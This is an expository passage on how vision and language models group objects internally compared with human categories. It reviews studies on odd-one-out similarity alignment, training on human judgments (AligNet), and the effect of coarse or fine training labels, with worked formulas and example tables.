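### How models group things internally

The choice of name would matter less if the internal representation closely followed human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined this with more than 40 language models and 1,049 words from classic psychology experiments, which people had sorted into 34 categories. The researchers used a program to divide the words into the same number of groups, based only on the models' internal numbers.

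On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap between the two sets of groups averaged about 0.55 in the models' best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models converge on human concepts. In most models, the internal similarities between words like "robin" and "bird" also correlated only weakly, usually below 0.2, with human ratings of how typical each member is of its category.

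Shani and colleagues also scored how economically each grouping summarizes the words. The score has two parts, and lower is better. One is the average spread of the words within each group. The other is the number of bits that a group's name provides about which item it is:

log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n log₂ n

where N is the number of items and n is the size of each group. With the eight photographs of deer and foxes from earlier, two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and four pairs give 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Finer groups therefore cost more bits but usually have less spread.

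The models' groups scored better than people's at every number of groups the researchers tried. The researchers think models compress information more aggressively, while people accept less tidy categories because these support flexible reasoning. But the comparison favors the models, because the program looked for groups with as little spread as possible in the models' own numbers, and nobody chose human categories that way.

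The study can't show which level models use by default, because the researchers set the number of groups. Most of the categories were also broad ones like "furniture". More groups might have separated chairs from tables, and even more might have separated kitchen chairs from armchairs. As with the neighbor lists, the same representation can support categories at several levels.

In medicine, a model's internal order can run against the human one. In *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies*, Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues (2026) tested five models that match chest X-rays to written labels. They arranged the labels in a taxonomy with 117 entries and looked for errors that crossed its main branches. Confusing a fracture with a lung nodule crosses branches, while confusing it with weakened bone does not, because fractures and weakened bone are both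 skeletal problems. A standard accuracy score would not distinguish these two errors.

The model with the best standard score made cross-branch errors in 19.5% of cases. Three others made them in less than 2%, but their standard scores were much lower. The researchers also checked whether each model's representation ordered terms from general to specific as the taxonomy does. On their scale, 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The five models scored from 0.72 to −0.69, and BiomedCLIP, a model built for medicine, scored lowest. A general model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.86 after the researchers trained it on the taxonomy.

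In the hospital example, each answer would have looked familiar to the radiologist because all five models picked from labels that doctors use. The radiologist could not have told from those labels that some of the models arranged the underlying concepts in a very different order.

### What a name can reveal

Expert personas show why the name a model gives an object is weak evidence of how the model represents it. In the usual design, the vision encoder converts the picture into numbers without any input from the prompt, so it represents the roe deer the same way whether the ranger asks a plain question or tells the model to be a zoologist. If the answer changes from "deer" to "roe deer", the change must come from later parts of the model.

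LLaVA, for example, represents images in more detail than its answers suggest. Its names for species were mostly too broad, even when the prompt asked for more detail. But *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* reports that a simple classifier trained on LLaVA's visual features identified bird species in a standard set of 200 about 80% of the time. Accuracy was still 73% after the step that aligns these features with language. The two studies may have used different versions of LLaVA, but their results fit what Shahgir and colleagues found for shapes without names.

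A narrow name can be just as misleading. The Llama model that listed a "white Scotch fir" had combined familiar words into a plausible name for a tree that doesn't exist. Someone who judged the model's categories by its vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to distinguish this kind of tree from others.

Premise 3 looks doubtful for the words that general vision-language models use. Without any special training, the two models in Sawyer's study used basic-level names for more than half of the pictures, and word matching probably missed basic-level names for some of the others. The evidence is thin because it comes from two fairly small models, with no human comparison group. But if a developer only wants a general model to use the word "deer", a short instruction may well be enough.

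The ranger can find the level a classifier like SpeciesNet uses by reading its list of labels. With a general model, the ranger has no such list, and the answer "deer" does not show whether the model groups that animal with other deer or with everything that stands in a clearing at dusk. To find out, someone would have to test which pictures the model treats as similar.

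## Matching a model's sense of similarity to people's

To find out which pictures a model treats as similar, researchers mostly borrow tests that psychologists developed for people. They give the same items to people and the model and compare the answers. This measures representational alignment, the agreement about similarity that helped Wynn's programs learn human values. The comparison bears on premise 3 because it can reveal differences that don't show up in a model's labels, and on premise 4 because researchers have begun to train models to reduce these differences.

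### Odd ones out and rank correlations

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least. The other two are the pair they see as most similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives two examples. When the pictures show a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both choose the cake. When they show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because the models depend more on superficial features such as background color and texture.

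A model can do this task without words. Researchers take its representations of the three pictures, calculate how similar each pair is, and treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. Guessing would score about 33%.

In other tests, people rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, or arrange many pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Researchers average the answers into a table with one number for every pair, and make the same kind of table from the model's representations. The two tables use different scales, so researchers usually compare only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar.

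Suppose the ranger has photographs of a roe deer, a red deer, a fox and a parked jeep, and the photographs of the roe deer and the jeep happen to show the same clearing. The ratings and similarities in this table are invented.

| Pair | People's rating | Model's similarity | People's rank | Model's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe deer and red deer | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
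| Red deer and fox | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Roe deer and fox | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Red deer and jeep | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Roe deer and jeep | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Fox and jeep | 0 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Here it is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

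The same numbers also give an odd-one-out score. The four photographs form four triplets, and the model agrees with people on three of them. In the fourth, which contains the roe deer, the fox and the jeep, people would leave out the jeep, but the model leaves out the fox. The shared clearing lowers both scores, but the ranger can't tell that from either score alone. To find out what kind of similarity a model gets wrong, researchers have to score different kinds of triplets separately.

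### The noise ceiling

People also disagree with each other, so nobody should expect a model to score 100%. The noise ceiling is how much people agree with one another on a task. If five people have judged a triplet, researchers can check whether each person's choice matches the majority of the other four. When four people choose the jeep and one chooses the fox, the four match and the fifth does not, so the agreement is 80%.

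The name "ceiling" is misleading when the model's score is its agreement with the majority. In this example, a model that chooses the jeep scores 100%, while the people averaged 80%. The ceiling is then the score of a typical person, and a model can exceed it without being more humanlike than people are. If a test has only one person's answer for each triplet, the model can't gain this advantage, and the ceiling comes closer to a true limit.

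### Training models on human judgments

A team including Lampinen and Greff tried to give vision models a more human sense of similarity. Its main paper is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). The team started with THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The dataset covers 1,854 objects, but the choices involve only one picture of each. According to Lampinen and Greff, large models trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfit (fit those pictures too closely) and lose many of their earlier skills. The team therefore used a three-step method.

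The researchers first built a teacher, a model that imitates human choices. They started with SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on captioned pictures, and left it unchanged. They trained only a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the list of numbers for a picture. A penalty kept W from rearranging the pictures more than necessary, so close neighbors mostly stayed close. The teacher's agreement with the human choices in THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, compared with a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

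The teacher also had to learn how divided people would be. For pictures A, B and C with pairwise similarities S, the method turns similarities into probabilities:

P(A and B are the closest pair) = e^S(A,B) / (e^S(A,B) + e^S(A,C) + e^S(B,C))

For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each answer in THINGS is a single choice, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how people's answers would split, and fitted the teacher to these estimates.

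In the second step, the researchers applied the teacher to new pictures. They took about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and grouped them into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. They then made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's probabilities for these triplets make up a dataset called AligNet, which is used in place of human judgments that would have been far too expensive to collect.

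In the third step, the researchers trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet, training reduced

Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The sum is zero only if the two agree completely. A second penalty kept the students close to their original state. The students included image classifiers of three sizes, a captioning model called CapPa, a smaller SigLIP, and two models that had learned from pictures alone, DINOv1 and DINOv2. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this training takes only a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train such models from scratch.

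### Results on coarse, fine and boundary judgments

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, from 473 people, with five answers for each triplet. Coarse triplets show things from three different categories, fine triplets show three things from the same category, and boundary triplets show two things from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model matched the majority of people, before and after training. The figures come from the supplement to the preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

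| Model | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| Medium classifier | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| Large classifier | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
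| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Agreement among people | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Training improved the coarse judgments most. Before training, the larger classifiers did little better than guessing. Afterwards, every model matched the majority more often than a typical person did. At category boundaries, the classifiers and SigLIP already scored between 82% and 94% before training, and only CapPa scored much lower.

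Fine judgments improved less, and DINOv1's did not improve at all. Every student still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, even though scoring against the majority favors the models. The gains may have been smaller because THINGS has only one picture of each object, so the teacher had no data on how people compare things of the same kind. The researchers were surprised that fine judgments improved as much as they did.

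The students also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people found hard. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to around 0.5. An overseer could use the uncertainty of such a model to find cases that need a second look.

In these results, the largest gap between models and people is above the basic level, in how broad kinds relate to each other. The medium classifier originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds, and training moved them towards other animals. Many models already seemed to match people at category boundaries. If those boundaries are basic-level ones, this weakens the case for training models to use the basic level.

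### How far the boundary test reaches the basic level

ImageNet has far more classes for dogs and birds than for most other things. To keep these from dominating Levels, the researchers grouped the 1,000 classes into 717 broader categories, with all dog breeds in one. However, when they needed two dogs for a boundary triplet, they took both from the same breed. A triplet could show two beagles and a bus, but not a beagle, a poodle and a bus. A model could therefore pass the boundary test by grouping dogs of the same breed, without grouping different breeds together. The fine triplets do not test whether it groups different breeds either, because each shows three dogs of one breed.

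The boundary triplets were also easy. The third picture came from another category, chosen at random, so it usually showed something unrelated, much like the wrong names in Rosch's speed test. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on these triplets, compared with 3.1 on fine ones and 3.3 on coarse ones. The classifiers had an advantage too, because they had been trained to separate the same ImageNet classes the pictures came from.

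The high scores therefore show that many models separate narrow classes from unrelated things. They are little evidence that a model's representation has anything like the basic level, and they cannot confirm that models already share it with people.

In a more relevant analysis from the paper, the researchers measured how the distances between pictures changed during training, and grouped the pairs by the narrowest category they shared. The table gives the medium classifier's average changes, expressed in standard deviations and calculated from the supplement's regression results. Negative numbers mean the pictures in a pair moved closer together relative to other pairs.

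| Narrowest shared category | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Basic | A poodle and a golden retriever | −1.51 |
| Superordinate | An owl and a poodle | −0.75 |
| None of these | An owl and a truck | +0.40 |

Training pulled different breeds of dog together almost as strongly as it pulled together dogs of the same breed. So the basic level also had room for improvement, though the boundary scores did not show it. The researchers never specified which level the student models should favor.

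This result depended on the human judgments. When the researchers used a teacher that had not learned from THINGS, pictures from the same basic category moved apart instead. They then picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which the two resulting models disagreed most and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the human-aligned model's similarities and at −0.12 with the other model's.

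### Effects on other tasks

A developer would also want to know whether such training weakens a model's other abilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues first tested one-shot learning, in which a simple classifier on top of the model learns from one labeled picture of each class. They compared results on ten sets of pictures before and after the training, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On a set of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its previous level.

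They also tested distribution shift, where the pictures a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. In these tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. This tests broader categories more directly than the boundary triplets do, and all the models improved. The models also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

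The training did not always help. According to the supplement, SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained almost no accuracy on such pictures and sometimes lost some. Better models may benefit less from this kind of training.

Students of the teacher that had not learned from THINGS made most of the same progress in one-shot learning, so that progress came mainly from learning from a strong model. Adding the human judgments brought a small but consistent further improvement. The human data may matter more under distribution shift, since some students did better than their own teacher on one of the four tests.

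In an earlier study, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They then tested how well the models learned new classes from 1 to 80 examples each. Models with high or low alignment with these judgments did better than those in between, so the relationship between alignment and performance was U-shaped.

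They had predicted this from a theory of communication. Alice describes a new object to Bob by telling him which of two familiar objects it resembles more. If they always agree about similarity, each answer gives Bob one bit of information. If they disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer gives him only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits, and he needs 1/C times as many answers. With 10% disagreement, he needs about 1.9 times as many, and with 40%, about 34 times as many. With 50%, the answers are useless to him. But with 90% disagreement, he again needs only 1.9 times as many, because he can learn to reverse what Alice tells him.

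This probably doesn't explain the models at the low end. A model that is nothing like people is more likely to have an unrelated sense of similarity than a reversed one. The worst-aligned models in Muttenthaler's study had rank correlations with human judgments just above zero, where the theory predicts the worst learning. The observed U shape may have another cause, but it still supports the conclusion that human-like similarity is often sufficient for learning from few examples but not necessary. A model that groups things in its own way can also be very capable.

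### Language models and general-purpose models

Models that learn mainly from text might share more of our sense of similarity, since people wrote the text. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 openly available models with 128 objects from THINGS. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "is a lion more similar to a banjo or a car?" and used the answers to place the objects on a map with 30 dimensions. They then rotated, shifted and scaled this map to fit a map based on human judgments, and calculated what share of the variation in the human map it explained.

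Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a language model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a good fit. Larger models also tended to fit better, but size made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for other properties. Training on images as well as text did not improve the fit. Some open models fitted the human map better than GPT-5.4, despite scoring much lower on standard tests of ability. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will have a more human sense of similarity.

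The study compared existing models, so it can't prove that instruction tuning was the cause. It also relied on written answers, so models without instruction tuning may have scored badly partly because they are worse at answering questions. More worrying for the ranger, the models matched people less well on animals and food than on furniture and containers.

General models that accept pictures did fairly well on Levels without special training. According to the supplement, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, matched the majority on 61.3% of coarse triplets, 61.3% of fine ones and 89.9% of boundary ones. On coarse and boundary triplets, it matched the majority about as often as a typical person did. It did worse on coarse triplets than the specially trained students, but better than every student before training. The gap in coarse judgments may therefore be partly a weakness of models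 that only process images. However, these results are based on the model's written answers, and its internal representations could differ from them.

### Whose judgments, and in what context

The ten million judgments in AligNet come from a single model, which disagreed with people on 38% of the triplets in THINGS. The student models trained on these judgments can inherit its mistakes along with what it learned from people. Their representations also became much more alike. This could make it harder for an overseer to catch errors by comparing several models, because models with the same teacher are more likely to make the same mistake.

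Even perfect human data would not settle whose sense of similarity a model should learn. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, had 115 people compare two pairs of words or pictures and choose the pair that was more similar. Where exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they agreed 52.8% of the time, when coin flips would agree about half the time. The usual way to express this is kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance:

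κ = (0.528 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.06

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Li and colleagues formed the pairs at random, so people must often have compared two pairs with little in common. Most of these comparisons probably mixed words with pictures, and people may agree more about words alone. Still, a developer would often learn very little from the majority answer about what the next person will think.

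Li and colleagues also tested 12 embedding models, which search engines and similar systems use to find related items. Text models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of comparisons between words. Models that handle both text and pictures matched people's choices in 52% to 57% of comparisons overall. These models did best when comparing pictures with pictures and worst when comparing words with words.

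Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgments may vary between individuals and cultures, and that copying human flaws may not be desirable. Experts categorize things in their field differently from novices, so a model that matches the judgments of thousands of online volunteers may not match those of a ranger or a radiologist.

One person's judgments also change with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a canoe, a dog and a cart with a horse. A standard model leaves out the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. But someone looking for pictures similar to a deer chose the dog and the horse cart.

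To allow for this, Born and colleagues trained a small addition to several vision models. The addition uses a context picture, such as the deer, to weight different aspects of the other pictures. The table shows how often each model predicted which picture people would leave out. The middle column is for a version that also learned from these human choices but ignored the context.

| Model | Unchanged | Trained without context | Trained with context |
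|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Classifier after AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

After AligNet training, further training without context added at most 2.4 percentage points, while context added about nine more. A single fixed arrangement of the pictures seems to reach a limit near 60% on this task. But the benefit of context comes partly from how the data were collected. People originally saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most similar to it, so knowing the central picture naturally helps predict their choices. Each set also had only one person's answer.

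Context matters for the ranger's four photographs as well. Someone counting animals would want the model to group the roe deer with the red deer, not the jeep. But if the ranger is looking for poachers, the pictures of the deer and the jeep from the same clearing may belong together.

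## Training on coarser or finer labels

AligNet changes a finished model by training it to copy human similarity judgments. A more direct method is to choose how coarse or fine the labels are when a model is first trained. If this works, premise 4 is easy to satisfy, because a lookup table is enough to change every "beagle" label in a training set to "dog".

### Labels for a dog expert

Many image classifiers learn from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 120 of which are dog breeds. In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) point out that such labels may suit an expert classifier of dog breeds but are very unlike the average person's categories.

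ImageNet's classes also differ somewhat from an expert's categories. Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts confirmed "dog" about as fast as they confirmed a breed, but no ImageNet class covers dogs as a whole. The usual training method also penalizes a model equally for mistaking a beagle for a basset or for a bus. The labels therefore don't train the model to place the two dogs close together, although their similar looks may have that effect anyway.

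### Adding the basic level

Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, asked whether a network would learn narrow classes better if it learned basic-level ones first, as children do. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, but basic-level categories such as "dog", "fish" and "wolf" are at very different heights. The researchers therefore had online workers label all 1,860 categories as subordinate, basic or superordinate, and settled some disagreements by hand, which gave them 308 basic-level classes.

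They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on these classes and then on the usual 1,000. The table shows how often the correct narrow class was among the network's top five predictions.

| Training before the 1,000 narrow classes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13 |
| The same 1,000 classes, for equal training time | 81.16 |
| 305 other classes, chosen at random | 81.17 |
| 308 basic-level classes | 81.48 |
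| 308 basic-level classes, whose output settings carried over to the narrow ones | 82.14 |

Longer training alone accounts for half of the two-point gain. The basic-level classes beat the random ones by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The remaining gain came from starting each narrower class with the settings the network had learned for the broader one, so all the dog breeds, for example, started with the settings for "dog".

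*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) used the same 308 classes to test how labels affect a network's representation. It compared a newer network's similarities with human ratings of 7,140 pairs of pictures. The network explained 38% of the variation in the ratings when trained on narrow labels and 57% when trained on basic-level labels. Training on narrow labels first and then basic-level ones also gave 57%, but the reverse order gave only 41%.

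The network trained with basic-level labels divided its pictures into three main groups: natural things, artificial things and dogs. Dogs probably got their own group because they make up more than a tenth of ImageNet. But Peterson and colleagues mention that a different network in earlier work matched the ratings about as well with narrow labels alone, so basic-level labels are not the only way to match them.

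They also tested how the networks generalize from a few examples. In the original experiment with people, someone might see a Dalmatian, hear that it is a "dax", and then pick out other daxes. After one Dalmatian, people often included other breeds of dog. After three Dalmatians, they did so less. To imitate this, the researchers made a network's willingness to extend the word to a new picture proportional to

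e^(−n × d)

where n is the number of examples and d is the distance between the new picture and the average of the examples. Suppose a poodle is one unit farther away than another Dalmatian. After one example, the poodle's score is e⁻¹, or 37%, of the Dalmatian's. After three, it is e⁻³, or 5%.

The network with only narrow labels hardly extended the word to other breeds. The three networks that had learned basic-level labels extended it much more, as people do. This is fairly good evidence that the labels changed how the networks group dogs. The drop after three Dalmatians is weaker evidence, because the n in the formula produces much of it for any network.

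### Broader than the basic level

Ahn and colleagues trained small networks on 30 basic-level categories, such as "lion" and "banana", on the 10 superordinate categories that contain them, or on both in turn. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representation to see which distinctions the representation still contained.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on superordinate categories (%) | Accuracy on basic categories (%) |
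|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 90 | 87 |
| Superordinate only | 93 | 80 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 94 | 85 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 93 | 86 |

Training on superordinate labels alone lowered basic-level accuracy by seven points, to 80%. That is still far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing, so the network had learned a lot about differences that its labels did not mark. Training on both levels removed most of the loss.

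The superordinate labels also made the networks' odd-one-out choices somewhat more like people's. When two of the three pictures came from the same superordinate category, the network trained only on basic labels matched people 87% of the time, and the others about 90%. When all three came from different superordinate categories, training on superordinate labels alone raised agreement from 59% to 63%. The networks ranked differently when compared with brain scans of three people. The network trained on superordinate and then basic labels fitted the scans best, with an average correlation of 0.54, and the one trained only on superordinate labels fitted them worst, at 0.42.

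One control experiment makes it less clear that the benefit comes from human categories. Ahn and colleagues first trained a network on randomly mixed categories, in which flutes, lemons and lions might form one class, and then on basic-level labels. It sometimes did about as well as a network first trained on real superordinate categories. The researchers suggest that broad classes lead a network to learn more features because their members have few obvious ones in common.

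### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In the most extreme test so far, *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs. These networks learned between 2 and 64 classes, and were compared with networks that learned the usual 1,000.

They drew the class boundaries using existing models, mainly an AlexNet and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. They found the direction along which CLIP's representations of the photographs vary most, roughly from natural to manufactured things, and split the photographs in half along it. Splitting again along the direction with the next most variation gives four classes, and so on. The new networks received only the photographs and their class numbers. With eight classes, a label carries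 at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, compared with almost 10 bits for 1,000 classes.

Mehta and Bonner then compared the networks with human similarity judgments from THINGS. With CLIP's classes, every network trained on 2 to 64 classes matched the judgments better than the networks trained on 1,000. The eight-class network also scored higher than all the well-known models in the comparison, including CLIP, though the researchers did not test whether those differences were statistically reliable. For 82% of the 1,854 objects, it matched people's judgments more closely than the 1,000-class network did. Networks trained on only 10,000 photographs also did better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full million. The advantage over 1,000 classes held for three newer network designs as well.

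To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers used scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in the higher visual areas. This result depends partly on the method, because when the researchers instead weighted each network's features to predict the human scans as well as possible, the eight-class network only approached the 1,000-class network, and 32 classes were enough to match it.

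CLIP's classes raise an obvious doubt. CLIP has learned from a huge number of captions, and some of that knowledge could reach the new networks through the class boundaries. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the three-bit limit applies to the label and not to the knowledge behind it. They therefore also made eight classes by hand, by combining three questions about each ImageNet class:

- Is it natural or artificial?
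- Is it small enough to hold in a hand?
- Does it belong indoors or outdoors?

A language model gave the first answers, and the researchers corrected them. The network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain scans and beat it on the similarity judgments, but did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's classes. So the benefit does not require a pretrained model's class boundaries.

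The boundaries still have to be meaningful. When the researchers divided the photographs by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and color, the resulting networks matched the brain worse than an untrained one. These networks never learned any real categories, whereas Ahn's network learned real basic-level labels after training on the random mixtures of flutes, lemons and lions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

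Nobody measured what the eight-class networks lost. Mehta and Bonner tested each network's accuracy only on its own classes, and they concede that fine-grained recognition requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions. Their main test was unlikely to reveal a loss, because they averaged each network's representations over all the pictures of an object before comparing objects. A network could confuse different examples of the same kind of object without lowering its score.

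### Why broad labels look human

Part of the explanation may lie in what the test rewards. It ranks all pairs of objects by similarity, and most pairs have little in common. THINGS contains 205 living things among its 1,854 objects, so the share of pairs that consist of two living things is

(205 × 204) / (1,854 × 1,853) ≈ 1.2%

A network can score well by separating animals, food and vehicles, even if it gets the similarities among animals wrong. The comparison of individual objects has the same weakness because it compares an owl, for example, with all the other objects in the set, most of which are not animals.

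The broad divisions are still a real part of how people see things. A network trained on 1,000 separate classes can learn to recognize every lizard without placing lizards near other animals. If one class covers a large group of natural things, the network has to learn features they share. Mehta and Bonner tested whether the 1,000-class network already had the same structure, hidden under finer detail. They kept only the few directions along which its representation varied most, but it still didn't match people as well as the broadly trained network did, so the broad labels had produced a different arrangement rather than a less detailed version of the same one.

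*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that changing the training objective affected how well networks matched human odd-one-out choices, while changing the architecture did not. The correlation between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their agreement with people was only about 0.10.

These results weaken one argument for the basic level. If training on eight broad classes is enough to make a network's similarity judgments human-like, developers do not need basic-level labels to achieve this, and a high similarity score does not show that a network has basic-level categories. But the results do not show that the basic level is a worse choice. Mehta and Bonner tested nothing between 64 and 1,000 classes, a range that includes Wang and Cottrell's 308. When they took broad classes from WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet, the match with people improved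 as the number of classes rose from 2 to 57, so the best number might be higher still. Rosch's findings about how people name and recognize things also don't depend on which labels train a network best.

### Ecoset

Ecoset falls within the skipped range. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) built this set of 1.5 million pictures from 565 basic-level categories, which they chose based on how people use words and how concrete people consider them. Networks trained on it were better models of the higher visual areas of the human brain. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* calls this improvement slight and reports that AlexNets trained on Ecoset and on ImageNet arranged its test pictures in strikingly similar ways.

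Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four types of network on Levels, their set of odd-one-out judgments, after training on either Ecoset or ImageNet. Each cell gives the percentage of a network's choices that matched the human majority, first for Ecoset and then for ImageNet.

| Network | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.8 / 38.4 | 44.4 / 44.3 | 55.5 / 49.8 |
| VGG-16 | 42.7 / 40.2 | 45.2 / 50.0 | 60.3 / 64.6 |
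| ResNet-50 | 45.0 / 46.5 | 44.8 / 50.0 | 63.9 / 91.9 |
| Inception v3 | 45.9 / 36.1 | 49.6 / 35.8 | 70.4 / 82.3 |

In Muttenthaler and colleagues' figures, the Ecoset and ImageNet networks each did better in six of the twelve comparisons, although the paper concludes that the Ecoset networks did worse in most settings. Training on Ecoset gave better results on coarse judgments for three of the four networks. The ImageNet networks had a clear lead only at category boundaries, where they averaged about ten points more, and the pictures in that test came from ImageNet's own classes.

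Training on everyday categories still left the Ecoset networks well short of human agreement. They matched the majority on only 43% to 46% of coarse triplets, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time and guessing would give 33%. Muttenthaler and colleagues think ImageNet's larger number of classes gave it an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with Mehta and Bonner's finding that eight classes worked better than a thousand, although the two teams used different tests. Separate basic-level labels also have the same gap as ImageNet's labels, one level higher. They distinguish dogs from cats and from buses, but don't indicate that dogs have more in common with cats than with buses.

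### When finer labels work better

Suppose the ranger only needs the labels "deer", "fox" and "bird". A model trained on finer labels can still be more accurate on these three than a model trained on them directly. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained some networks on the classes a task needed and others on finer classes, then tested both on the broader classes.

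| Task | Accuracy with broad labels (%) | Accuracy with finer labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 98.42 | 99.20 |
| Dog or cat | 92.68 | 94.67 |
| Fruit or vegetable | 89.65 | 93.15 |
| Ten groups of animals | 81.42 | 83.44 |
| Twenty groups of things | 85.04 | 85.05 |

On the first three tasks, a network trained with finer labels on only 40% of the pictures beat one trained with broad labels on all of them. Chen and colleagues explain that finer labels encourage a network to learn more features.

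Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found that finer labels helped mainly when a network had many adjustable numbers for each training picture. Small networks with plenty of pictures often did better with broad labels, because learning the extra distinctions hindered them.

Whether finer labels helped also depended on the task. In one set of tests, they never helped a small network tell cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since it could rely on features like paws and wheels. They always helped it separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, an artificial task that requires telling cats from dogs anyway. Chen and colleagues found that finer labels did help with animals and vehicles, possibly because they used a much larger network. Pirovano and colleagues did not test the most advanced models.

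They also recall a medical case with higher stakes, in which a classifier matched dermatologists at judging from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Training it on very specific diagnoses was crucial to that performance, even though the task had only two possible answers.

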